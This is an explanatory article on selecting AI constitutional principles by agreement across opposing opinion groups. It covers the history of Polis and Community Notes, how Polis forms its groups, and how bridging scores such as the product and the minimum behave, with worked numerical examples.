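# Choosing AI principles by agreement across opposing groups

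## What cross-group endorsement is and why it is used to choose AI principles

Cross-group endorsement is a method of selecting proposals by their support in each of several groups that usually disagree, whereas an ordinary vote counts all supporters together. Since 2023, researchers have used it to decide how an AI model should behave. Members of the public write short statements, such as "AI should be respectful", and vote on each other's. The organisers divide the voters into opinion groups, whose members tend to vote alike, and keep the statements that find support in every group. They reword each one as an instruction, or principle, and a developer trains a model on the resulting list.

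### Written principles and who writes them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a huge body of writing. Developers then train them further towards the behaviour they want. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The resulting values are spread across many individual judgements, so they are hard for outsiders to inspect or dispute.

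Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, replaces many of those judgements with a written set of principles called a constitution. During training, the model critiques and revises its own responses in light of the principles (Fortune, 2026). It also compares pairs of responses, and those comparisons guide further training. The principles used for the comparisons typically take the form "Choose the response that is more X," according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). Anyone who reads the constitution can see what the developer was aiming for, though the model may fall short of it.

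The documents that set out AI principles have become longer and less like lists. Anthropic used a set of standalone principles until January 2026, when it published a constitution that mostly explains values and the reasons for them. The company had come to believe that a model handles new situations better when it is given the reasons as well as the rule, though it kept fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters such as help with biological weapons. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that OpenAI had revised its Model Spec to rest on five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. This change matters for cross-group selection because a vote produces short, separate statements without reasons. Two people who agree that an AI should be respectful may have quite different reasons.

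Anthropic and OpenAI each write the principles for their own models. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments on its draft. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, while application developers and users direct the model within those limits. Neither company has called this arrangement final. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) conceded that a small number of developers set most of the values in AI models and that the public has little opportunity to contribute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) named AI that more people can "help shape" as an aim.

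Letting the public write an AI's principles is difficult because people disagree about what they should be. Huang and colleagues asked participants to vote on whether an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and on whether it should protect free speech even when the material is harmful or offensive. Two neighbours could easily vote opposite ways on both.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, argues that the aim in such disputes should be to find principles that people widely hold to be fair, rather than to work out which neighbour is right. He proposes choosing these principles through a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People may then accept the outcome even if they dislike some of the principles. This leaves open how a fair process should use the votes it collects.

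### Why a majority count looks inadequate

A bridging criterion is any rule that ranks or keeps items by their support across groups that usually disagree. It can rank statements differently from the more obvious method of counting total supporters. Suppose 100 voters fall into a group of 60 and a group of 40. Statement A has the support of 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller, which makes 57 plus 16 people, or 73% overall. Statement B has the support of 72% of each group, and so 72% overall. Counting total supporters puts A first. A bridging criterion puts B first, whether it compares support in each statement's weakest group (72% for B and 40% for A) or multiplies the two groups' rates, as the voting platform Polis does (about 0.52 for B and 0.38 for A).

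The totals don't show which group the unconvinced people belong to. Of the 27 who do not back A, 24 are in the smaller group and make up most of it. The 28 who do not back B come from both groups in proportion to size. Choosing B means one fewer supporter in a hundred, but it spares the smaller group a rule that most of its members do not support. Over a long list, a majority count can leave the same 40 people losing on every contested statement, with a constitution that the other 60 could have written alone.

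Raising the threshold does not solve this. If the groups have 90 and 10 members, a statement can reach 90% approval without one vote from the smaller group. Twitter (now X) once published user-written notes under misleading posts only if 84% of their ratings were "helpful", and later replaced that test with a bridging rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, compared the two by showing notes to survey respondents. The bridging rule was better at picking notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful. The researchers all worked at Twitter, which had built both rules, so the comparison was not independent, but it does show that a note can win a large supermajority without having broad appeal.

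Majority rule still has the advantage of giving every voter equal weight. Under a bridging criterion, a vote in the smaller group can count for more, because one person moves the approval rate of a group of 40 by 2.5 points and that of a group of 60 by about 1.7. The example also makes bridging look better than it otherwise might, because the two totals are nearly equal. If statements were judged only by their approval in the group that supports them least, one with 41% support in both groups would beat A, even though most people in each group do not back it.

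The case for accepting such trades depends largely on both groups sharing one model, which means the losing side cannot keep its own constitution. The case would be much weaker if each community had its own model, and Anthropic's memo also suggests using public input for that purpose.

### Where the idea came from

Bridging came to AI from social media. Aviv Ovadya, who studied internet platforms as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed "bridging-based ranking" as an alternative to the engagement-based ranking that platforms such as Facebook and YouTube mostly use. In engagement-based ranking, software predicts which items a user is most likely to click on, comment on or keep watching, and puts them at the top. Ovadya argued in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) that this creates a harmful loop. Sensational and divisive material attracts attention, so the ranking shows it to more people,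 which gives politicians and journalists who need an audience an incentive to produce it.

Bridging-based ranking changes which content is rewarded. Of two articles on immigration, it would rank the one that helps opposing sides understand each other above the one that leaves readers ranting. The software can do this from the pattern of reactions, without interpreting the text. In Ovadya's simplest example, which has a green party and a blue party, the post that members of both parties like goes to the top of the feed and the most divisive post goes to the bottom.

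Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, objected to a working paper of Ovadya's before the full report had appeared. Part of Ovadya's defence was that no ranking is neutral, since even a chronological feed favours the people who post most. The same applies to AI principles, because a developer who declines to use a bridging criterion still has to choose the principles somehow. This answers the charge that bridging biases an otherwise neutral choice, but it does not establish that bridging is the right criterion.

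In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) extended the idea from feeds to public consultations and face-to-face deliberation, with the goal of increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. The pattern that matters most in choosing principles is what they called "diverse approval", when an item wins support from people who would normally disagree. They distinguished this from showing people more from the other side, which research they cited suggests can make relations worse. They also cautioned that there was limited evidence that any of these patterns indicates real bridging.

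The practice is older than the name. YourView, an Australian site that ran before the 2013 federal election, gave its users a credibility score that rose when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. The two best-known systems also began before Ovadya's report:

- Polis is open-source software for large consultations, first developed in 2012. Participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's; the software sorts the voters into opinion groups and shows organisers which statements have support in all of them. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe its use in Taiwan, where it fed into decisions on the regulation of Uber and Airbnb, among other issues.
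- Community Notes, which began as a Twitter pilot named Birdwatch in January 2021, lets users attach explanatory notes to posts that may mislead. Other users rate the notes, and a note appears to the public only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. It places raters along a continuous range of viewpoints and so needs no fixed groups.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to gather principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on the principles with the broadest agreement across groups.

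Success in one of these settings does not guarantee success in another. A Community Note adds information to a post, and people who differ on politics can still agree that its source is sound. A principle for an AI model often expresses a value, and there may be no source to check. Also, if a note fails to win cross-group support, the post stays up without it, but a model must still respond in some way to a question that no selected principle covers.

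### Hopes and worries

People who favour choosing principles by cross-group endorsement hope that the public will see the result as legitimate. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research on deliberative forums in which citizens were more willing to accept even unfavourable outcomes when they thought the process was fair and inclusive. But people in such forums hear arguments and have to answer them, so the effect may not hold when participants only vote on short statements, and it may not extend to users who never voted. Another question is who should pick the bridging criterion. Ovadya wanted to ask the people affected what platforms should reward, and an AI company could similarly be expected to ask the public which voting rule to use, rather than adopt one on the public's behalf.

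A second reason to use cross-group endorsement is that principles both sides support should outlast principles one side imposed, because neither side has much reason to discard them if it gains power. This depends on why people agreed. The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished agreement that each side affirms for its own moral reasons from a truce that holds only while the balance of power lasts. It is unclear whether a table of agree and disagree votes can distinguish the two.

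Cross-group endorsement is also meant to protect minorities from domination by the majority, which is the reason both Small and colleagues and Huang and colleagues give for scoring statements group by group. But a minority gets this protection only if the method recognises it as a group. If its members are too few or too scattered for that, a prejudice against them shared by the two large groups would pass a bridging criterion.

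Perhaps the most familiar worry about cross-group endorsement is that it favors blandness. Ovadya and Thorburn asked whether rewarding diverse approval would encourage shallow content, such as cat memes. A constitution can have the same problem. Hardly anyone votes against respect, but an instruction to be respectful doesn't help a model choose between two respectful answers. It is unclear how many of the principles that pass a cross-group vote would change what a model does.

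Requiring agreement across groups may also exclude values that matter a great deal to a few people. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a site for fans of two rival basketball teams, the Boston Celtics and the New York Knicks, where the only posts both sides approve of are about Kadeem Allen, who had played for both. Ranking posts by diverse approval would give Allen far more prominence than most fans want and push down what each side came to discuss. They worry more that moderate comments would gain visibility while people with stronger ideological views went unrepresented. A constitution could similarly leave out a principle that one community cares about intensely, even if the other group objected only mildly, because an agree-or-disagree vote does not record how much anyone cares.

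The remaining worry is that the list leaves out statements on which the groups split, and these may concern the cases in which a model most needs direction. Users will ask about those cases anyway, and the model's behaviour will then depend on the developer's other instructions, the text it learned from, or how it weighs one agreed principle against another. Huang and colleagues left that weighing to the model. If two groups want an AI to be honest and to prevent harm, but disagree about which should give way, it is unclear how much their endorsement of both principles settles.

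## Deciding which groups must agree

Whether opposing groups agree on a statement depends on how the groups are defined. Organisers can infer the groups from the votes, ask participants which group they belong to, or forgo groups and place everyone on a continuous scale of viewpoints. These approaches can produce different principles from the same votes.

### Learned groups, declared groups and a scale

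Polis infers its groups from votes, so organisers don't have to guess beforehand what will divide people, and unexpected divisions can emerge. They also don't need sensitive personal details. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) expects companies to accept such methods more readily, partly because privacy law can require companies to disclose what they have inferred about a user's politics or religion. But behaviour may not reveal the divisions that matter most, and for those cases the paper suggests letting people identify their own groups.

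Declared groups are easier to interpret. On Remesh, a platform for large online dialogues, participants write opinions and vote on a few of each other's, and a model predicts the missing votes. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) divided Remesh participants into political groups and measured an opinion's consensus by its approval in the group that liked it least. A high score means that people on different political sides approved, though some of the approvals are predictions. But the organiser has to choose which trait defines the groups. If everyone is sorted by politics, a split between religious and secular participants has no effect on the score.

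People who share a label can also disagree. Lee, Zhang and Yang (2017), in *Do two parties represent the US?*, clustered answers to US opinion surveys and compared the centres of two clusters with the average positions of Democrats and Republicans. The clusters were significantly further apart than the parties. In 1990, one cluster lay well to the left of the average Democrat and the other lay between the two parties. Some of the extra distance comes from the method, since clustering is designed to find separated groups, while a party average blends members who differ. Even so, the clusters divide the public differently from party labels.

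With a continuous scale like the one Community Notes uses, organisers don't have to choose the number of groups or assign people near the middle to one of them. The result is harder to explain to the public because organisers can't report approval rates by group. Ovadya and Thorburn list the choice between clusters and a scale as an open question. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) offers another alternative. Its guarantees cover every subset of voters, so nobody has to choose groups in advance.

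Declared political groups are the more direct test of whether a constitution is acceptable to both left and right. Learned groups suit an organiser who doesn't yet know what people disagree about.

### How Polis finds its groups

Huang and colleagues used Polis's standard method to find the groups in Anthropic's experiment. Small and colleagues explain that method using Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, which had almost 2,000 participants.

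The software starts with a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as -1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything. Polis fills each empty cell with the column mean, the average of the votes cast on that statement. If 60 people agree, 20 disagree and 20 pass, the mean is 0.4, so Polis puts 0.4 in that column's empty cells.

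These averages can make up most of the table. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes and 275 statements survived moderation, so real votes could fill at most 14% of the cells. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects on democratic grounds that filling cells with averages attributes views to people who never expressed them.

Polis also removes anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, because their rows would be made up almost entirely of averages and would clump together in the middle. Small and colleagues call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. In the Uber consultation, the rule left 1,238 participants and excluded more than a third of the people who took part, who therefore had no influence on the groups.

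After moderation, 98 statements remained, so each participant's votes can be treated as a point in a space of 98 dimensions. Polis uses principal components analysis (PCA) to reduce this space to a flat map. PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Polis keeps only these two directions, and people who vote alike usually end up close together on the map.

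The first direction in the Uber data separated the company's supporters from its opponents and accounted for 22% of the variance, a measure of how much the votes differ. The second had more to do with attitudes to regulation and accounted for 6.2%. The map therefore left out about 72% of the variance, much of which may be noise, though some could reflect a smaller division. Grossi adds that PCA was not designed for two-valued data such as agree and disagree votes.

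The positions of people who voted on few statements still need a correction. Their rows consist mostly of averages, which puts them near the centre of the map even if their votes were unusual. Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues admit that the correction is somewhat ad hoc. Later versions of Polis tend to show divisive statements early, so a person's first few votes can push them too far out.

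The next step, k-means clustering, divides the map into k groups. The algorithm places k centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. To save computing time, Polis first forms 100 small clusters, then runs k-means on those to make two, three, four and five groups. Grossi points out that k-means can leave some people far from the centre of their own group because it minimises a total of squared distances. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, grants in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to detect groups, but defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret.

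Polis then chooses between the four results using the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's average distance from its own group with its average distance from the nearest other group. A value near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a value near 0 means that many points lie close to a border between groups. Polis adopts the number of groups with the highest value, but only after it has come out best four times in a row, so that the display doesn't keep changing as votes arrive.

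In Taiwan this produced two groups, one for Uber and one against. Both wanted drivers to carry liability insurance, and both put safety first.

### When the groups are not really opposed

The silhouette coefficient can compare divisions into two, three, four or five groups, but it can't test whether people form a single group, because calculating it requires distances to a second group. Polis therefore looks for at least two groups, and k-means will split people into two groups even when they all think alike.

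Suppose that 90% of 1,000 broadly like-minded people support a statement, and that when they are split into two equal opinion groups, 92% of one group and 88% of the other support it. The organisers could truthfully announce that both groups endorse the statement, but this adds very little to the original 90%. A bridging criterion would still give lower scores to the statements on which the groups differ most, even if those differences were slight and nobody outside the consultation had ever noticed them.

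The Uber groups were more clearly opposed than the groups in Anthropic's experiment. The facilitators had invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, whose interests conflicted before anyone voted, and the software then found a division over Uber. In Anthropic's experiment, Polis found two groups, shown as 708 and 386 people (which adds up to more than the sample of 1,002), but Huang and colleagues describe the polarisation as relatively low. They scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement, and the median score was 0.70. If the rates were equal, about 84% of each group agreed with the median statement.

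Americans may have agreed about most of what a chatbot should do, in which case the bridging criterion was barely needed and did little harm. It would be more troubling if the public was divided in ways that votes about chatbots don't reveal. The two groups might, for example, have been people who trust new technology and people who don't, with Democrats and Republicans in both. Agreement between them would then be weak evidence of agreement between left and right. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography, which helps include different people in the vote but doesn't determine how the software groups them.

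Ovadya and Thorburn raise the same problem when they ask how a system could distinguish deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the divide between librarians and people who like fishing. Polis sometimes finds a familiar divide. In 2018, about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, a town split over national politics, used it to discuss how to improve the area. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the two resulting groups as more socially progressive than the other. But the software doesn't label its groups, so someone has to work out from the votes what separates them.

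### How organisers and software shape the map

The groups also depend on which statements people can vote on. Organisers usually write some "seed statements" themselves so that the first participants have something to vote on. Huang and colleagues wrote 21, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. They thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference because the final set had 275 statements. That is a reasonable point about numbers, but the seeds also showed participants what a suitable statement looked like. Small, Vendrov and colleagues warn that seeds can have an outsized influence on a discussion.

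Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, reanalysed 119 Polis conversations and found a median of 23 seed statements per conversation. Participants disagreed in 29.4% of their votes on seeds, compared with 17.0% of their votes on each other's statements. PCA gives more weight to statements on which votes vary more, so seeds probably affect the map out of proportion to their number.

Moderators decide which statements participants can vote on. Participants in Anthropic's experiment submitted 1,127 statements, and most of them did not reach the final 275. Many of the reasons for removal were uncontroversial, such as duplication or nonsense. But the moderators also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because the model had no way to do this. Participants might well have disagreed about that statement, but once it was removed, their disagreement could not affect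 how they were grouped.

Small, Vendrov and colleagues report that moderators of other conversations have removed reasonable positions that challenged the organisers' framing of the question. They now recommend removing only abusive material. Gelauff's data are somewhat more reassuring. Rejected statements had drawn more passes than similar statements in the same conversations, but not significantly more disagreement, which suggests that moderators mostly removed statements people found unclear or irrelevant. But this comparison covers only statements that had at least ten votes from other participants before their removal, and about half the conversations used strict moderation, in which nobody else sees a statement until a moderator accepts it.

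Keeping near-duplicates can also distort the map. PCA is based on which votes go together, so 20 versions of one complaint can give that complaint too much influence. Small, Vendrov and colleagues note that people could exploit this to entrench a divisive issue and crowd out newer ones. They propose giving less weight to statements that closely resemble others.

How the software chooses which statement to show next also matters. From 2018 until March 2025, Polis gave priority to statements that earlier participants had agreed with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with had 121 times the priority of an otherwise equal statement everyone disagreed with. Few later participants would see the second statement, and Polis would fill in the missing votes based on the handful of people who had. A bug then gave all statements equal priority from March 2025 until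 July 2026, so conversations from that period may not be comparable with earlier ones, even if the organisers used the same settings.

### Checking the groups

An organiser can test the groups by running the analysis again after voting closes. Gelauff did this for 112 conversations, applying Polis's range of two to five groups to the final votes. The new analysis found the same number of groups as originally reported in only 70 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine. The number of conversations with five groups rose from three to 12. For a constitution, this could change which statements are accepted, since a statement that satisfies two large groups may not win enough agreement in one of five smaller ones.

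The mismatch arises because Polis starts each calculation from the result of the last one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes and moderation decisions came in. The data organisers can download contain only the final state, and Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from them. Organisers who publish only the groups shown in Polis are reporting one of several defensible groupings, though the new ones aren't necessarily better.

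polis-community's *red dwarf*, an open-source Python tool, can do such reruns. It loads exported Polis votes and lets users set the smallest and largest number of groups to try. By August 2026, two other consultation platforms, Agora and Voxit, had replaced Polis's own engine with *red dwarf*.

*Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) offers a useful model for the first check, varying the number of groups. It analysed public feedback on the city budget in Austin, Texas, tried two, three and four clusters, and found that three gave the clearest picture. When the researchers resampled the 2020 responses and clustered them again, an average of 98.6% of respondents stayed in the same group. This stability shows that the groups aren't an accident of who responded, but it doesn't show that they are opposed, because clustering can split a continuous range of opinion in the same place every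 time. Counting the statements that most of one group supports and most of another rejects helps to test for opposition. If there are none, the groups differ only in degree on the questions asked.

The second check is to compare learned groups with declared ones. Polis lets organisers ask participants about themselves and leaves those answers out of the clustering. Organisers could ask about political leaning, see how each learned group divides, and recalculate each statement's support among left-leaning and right-leaning participants. A statement that passes with the learned groups but fails with the declared ones lacks the cross-party support its score might suggest.

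A third check is to compare the bridging ranking with a plain ranking by total approval. Hafid and colleagues tested total approval among other alternatives and found that no selection method did best on every democratic criterion. If the two rankings choose almost the same statements, the bridging criterion has changed little. Either people broadly agree or the software may have divided them into the wrong groups, and repeating the comparison with declared groups can help show which. Huang and colleagues published their anonymised votes and code, so anyone can compare the two rankings for Anthropic's public constitution. A comparison by party would also need political information about the participants.

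## Scoring a statement by agreement across groups

After organisers choose the groups, a scoring rule combines each statement's approval rates in those groups into a single number. Polis multiplies the rates, while Remesh takes the lowest. The two rules differ most on statements that one group strongly supports and another only tolerates, and changing the number of groups affects their scores very differently.

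### From votes to a group-aware score

Polis starts by estimating how likely a random member of a group is to agree. If A people in the group agreed with a statement and N people voted on it in any way, the estimate is

P = (1 + A) / (2 + N)

The extra 1 and 2 work like two imaginary votes, one for the statement and one not. Small and colleagues included them so that the estimate is ½ when nobody has voted. They also keep a statement from scoring very high on only a few votes. One agree vote out of one gives 0.67 instead of 1, five out of five give 0.86, and 50 out of 50 give 0.98.

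Group-aware consensus (GAC) is the product of these estimates over all k groups:

GAC = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

A score near 1 means almost everyone in every group agrees. If three groups back a statement unanimously but only 10% of a fourth agree, the score is about 0.10. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the aim as ensuring that even one small group can keep a statement from scoring well if the group is united against it.

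The imaginary votes are a weak safeguard against small samples. In Anthropic's experiment, which had two groups, the lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723. A statement with five agree votes out of five in each group would score 0.73 and pass, while one with 84 out of 100 in each group would score 0.69 and fail, despite much better evidence of broad support. Even if only 55% of a group agreed with a statement, five randomly chosen members would all agree about one time in 20.

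The size of the correction also matters. The Python version of Polis's analysis used 0.75 and 1.5 in place of 1 and 2 until jucor (2026), a contributor to the code, changed them to match the original. A statement with four agree votes out of four in each of two groups would score 0.75 with the old constants, which is above 0.723, and 0.69 with the new ones, which is below it.

### What a pass does to the score

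A pass counts towards N but not towards A, so it lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. If 70 people in each of two groups agree with a statement, five disagree and 25 pass, its GAC is 0.48. If 86 in each group agree, 14 disagree and nobody passes, the GAC is 0.73, even though nearly three times as many people disagree. People who never saw a statement don't affect its score.

Whether this is reasonable depends on what people mean by passing. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could press a button marked "Pass / Unsure" out of indifference, doubt or confusion. None of these is an endorsement, and a statement that puzzles a quarter of voters would make a poor instruction for a model. But many people may pass on a statement about something specialised, such as adapting answers for people with a particular disability, even though they don't object to it.

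*Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024) treats the choice of denominator as separate from the choice of threshold. Its simplest measure counts only votes for and against, which would give the first statement 93% approval in each group. Organisers can calculate approval with both denominators. A large gap between the results suggests that the statement needs clearer wording or better-informed voters, and a second vote could show which is needed.

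### Multiplying or taking the minimum

The minimum-approval rule scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the groups' rates, the score is

b = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

Konya, Schirch and colleagues used this rule on Remesh to draft guidelines for AI assistants (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023). They compare the rule to judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, with groups in place of individuals.

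The invented figures below show how the rules can rank statements differently. The larger group has 700 people and the smaller has 300, and the scores leave out Polis's small correction. Ranks are in brackets.

| The AI should… | Larger group | Smaller group | All voters | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| admit uncertainty | 90% | 90% | 90% (2) | 0.81 (1) | 0.90 (1) |
| correct users' mistakes | 100% | 73% | 92% (1) | 0.73 (2) | 0.73 (3) |
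| keep answers short | 84% | 84% | 84% (3) | 0.71 (3) | 0.84 (2) |
| answer any lawful question | 98% | 45% | 82% (4) | 0.44 (5) | 0.45 (5) |
| cite sources | 70% | 98% | 78% (5) | 0.69 (4) | 0.70 (4) |

A majority of all voters supports each of the five statements. If the organisers wanted four principles, a count of all voters would leave out citing sources, while either bridging rule would leave out answering any lawful question, which most of the smaller group does not support. If they wanted two, both bridging rules would select admitting uncertainty, but the product would add correcting users' mistakes and the minimum would add keeping answers short.

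Multiplying the groups' agreement rates lets high agreement in one group offset lower agreement in another. Rates of 100% and 72.3% give a product of 0.723, and so do two rates of about 85%. But no group's rate can exceed 100%, so a product of 0.723 requires an estimated rate of at least 72.3% in every group. Anthropic's cut-off therefore also set a fairly demanding minimum for each group.

At lower scores the offsetting can go much further. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) imagine groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement with 60 supporters. If 60% of each group supports it, the product of the two rates is 0.36. If the supporters are 30 people from the larger group and all 30 from the smaller, the product rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group no longer supports the statement. For a fixed number of supporters, the product is highest when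 half come from each group, because this creates the most pairs of supporters from opposite groups. There are 900 such pairs in the second case and 756 in the first. The minimum of the two rates is highest when both groups support the statement at the same rate.

The minimum seems the better fit for a constitution, because the aim is to find principles that every group endorses and the score can be quoted directly in a public claim such as "at least 84% of each group agreed". But the choice between the minimum and the product may have little effect on most of the list. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found that the two scores tracked each other closely in four Polis datasets, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Each dataset had two main groups, so the result may not hold for consultations with four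 or five.

Dong and colleagues also describe a score that rewards shared rejection: a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). A statement with 10% approval in both groups gets 0.82, the same as one with 90% in both. This could help organisers find shared prohibitions, but they couldn't write one just by reversing a rejected statement, because people who reject "The AI should always obey the user" don't necessarily want an AI that never obeys.

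### Softer versions of the minimum

The minimum ignores everything outside the least favourable group. If that group stays at 45%, the score is the same whether 50% or 100% of everyone else agrees. It also ignores group size. Konya and colleagues acknowledge both problems and offer a more flexible score, a weighted average of the groups' rates:

R = Σ wⱼaⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = e^(α(b − aⱼ)) × sⱼ^β

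Here aⱼ is a group's approval rate, sⱼ is its share of the population, and b is the lowest approval rate among the groups. Raising α gives more weight to groups with low approval, and raising β gives more weight to large groups. The score is the overall approval rate when α = 0 and β = 1, and the lowest group's rate when β = 0 and α is very large. The statement about answering any lawful question scores 0.82 at the first setting and 0.45 at the second. With α = 5 and β = 0, it scores about 0.49, so the larger group's higher approval raises the score only a little.

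Blair and colleagues use another family of scores, called p-means. They raise each group's approval rate to the power p, average the results weighted by group size, and then take the p-th root. The same statement scores 0.82 at p = 1, where the score equals overall approval, and 0.72 at p = −1. As p falls further, the score approaches the lowest group's rate, 0.45.

A statement can also be scored by the median across groups. Hafid and colleagues used the median across political groups to measure how well a selection served people, because one badly served group can determine the minimum. But they kept the minimum for measuring consensus. The median is less suited to that purpose, since with five groups, a statement could have a high median even if two groups rejected it outright.

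Softening makes sense when organisers doubt that a low agreement rate is real, or when a group is so small that a handful of people could block a statement. But it also lets organisers adjust α, and a small change could bring a statement they favour onto the list. Fixing α before the vote would remove the temptation to do this.

### The same cut-off with more groups

A product shrinks as the number of groups grows, because each new group multiplies the score by a number below 1. A cut-off of 0.723 therefore becomes much stricter:

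| Number of groups | Score if 85% of every group agrees | Approval needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 94% |

A statement's score can fall without anyone changing a vote. If two groups each approve a statement at 85%, and the software splits one of them into two halves that also approve it at 85%, the score falls from 0.72 to 0.61. This matters in practice because Gelauff's reanalysis often produced a different number of groups from the one Polis had reported. The Computational Democracy Project describes a high-scoring option as one with 70–80% support in all groups. That support gives a score of 0.49 to 0.64 with two groups, which would have failed Anthropic's cut-off, and 0.17 to 0.33 with five.

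The simplest fix is to take the k-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean. If 85% of every group agrees, the result is 0.85 for any number of groups. This makes cut-offs easier to compare between consultations and keeps the ranking within each consultation the same.

It also weakens each group's power to block a statement. With two groups and a cut-off of 0.85, a statement that everyone in one group supports needs 72.3% agreement in the other to pass. With five groups, a statement that everyone in four of them supports needs only about 44% in the fifth. Weighting the mean by group size would weaken small groups further. If one group has 90% of the voters and 95% of them agree, the weighted geometric mean is still 0.81 when only 20% of the other group agrees.

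The minimum avoids these problems because it stays the same when a group is split into two identical halves. But real estimates are noisy, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. In 2023, Konya and colleagues compared support for their guidelines across 19 overlapping demographic segments, each with at least 100 people. With 19 separate groups of 100 and true support of 75% in each, the lowest measured support would average about 67%. Organisers who use the minimum should therefore keep the number of groups small or collect more votes from each.

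### A cut-off or a fixed number of statements

Organisers who set a cut-off in advance control how much support each principle must have, but not how many principles they get. They assume that a particular level of support, such as 80% approval in every group, is enough in itself. A divided public might produce a very short list or none. This would be inconvenient for a developer, but it would accurately reflect how little the groups agreed on.

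If the organisers choose a fixed number of statements, they always get a list, but the last few statements may have little support. They must also assume that they know how long a constitution should be. Huang and colleagues used this approach to select 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, and reached 95 at a score of 0.723. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold.

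Fixing the number of statements also means that including one can leave out another. Three wordings of one popular idea could take places that would otherwise go to two other ideas, which is one reason to count distinct ideas, as Huang and colleagues did. Merging duplicates doesn't ensure a balanced list, though. In the basic version of top-k selection that Revel and colleagues analyse, each item's score counts separately, so the chosen items could all please the same people. Proportional rules address this by evaluating the set as a whole.

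Huang and colleagues also considered keeping every statement and using each in training in proportion to its score. This would avoid a sharp cutoff between scores of 0.72 and 0.73. But the lowest-scoring statement, at 0.04, would still influence the model about a twenty-fourth as much as the highest, at 0.96.

A combination seems more defensible than any of these alone. Organisers could require a minimum approval rate in every group, announce it before voting starts, and set a maximum length for the list. If too few statements qualified, the organisers would publish a shorter constitution instead of lowering the minimum.

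### Scores based on a fraction of the votes

Polis calculates approval only from votes people cast, whereas Remesh also includes predicted votes. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) warn in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* that predictions are risky when a statement is scored by its lowest approval in any group. With many demographic groups, one mistaken prediction of low agreement can exclude a statement that bridges the most important divide. In their work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, they therefore also kept statements that did well on a version of the Community Notes method.

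Missing votes can also distort Polis's rankings through their effect on the groups. Blair and colleagues took complete approval votes on 12 and 16 candidates from two French presidential elections, removed some of them and recalculated the scores. When they removed votes at random, the GAC ranking became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half remained. When they imitated the way Polis chooses which statements to show, the rankings at low voting rates tended to run opposite to the correct one. In the median Polis dataset in the public collection they used, participants cast only 15.5% of the possible votes.

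This test is harsher than most real consultations in one respect. Blair and colleagues kept Polis's seven-vote minimum, and with at most 16 candidates to vote on and only 15% of votes remaining, almost nobody would have reached it. Participants in Anthropic's experiment cast more than 30 votes each on average. But GAC also gave a strange result with complete data. In the 2007 election, it ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th out of 12, although 47% of voters approved of him, more than any other candidate in the top five.

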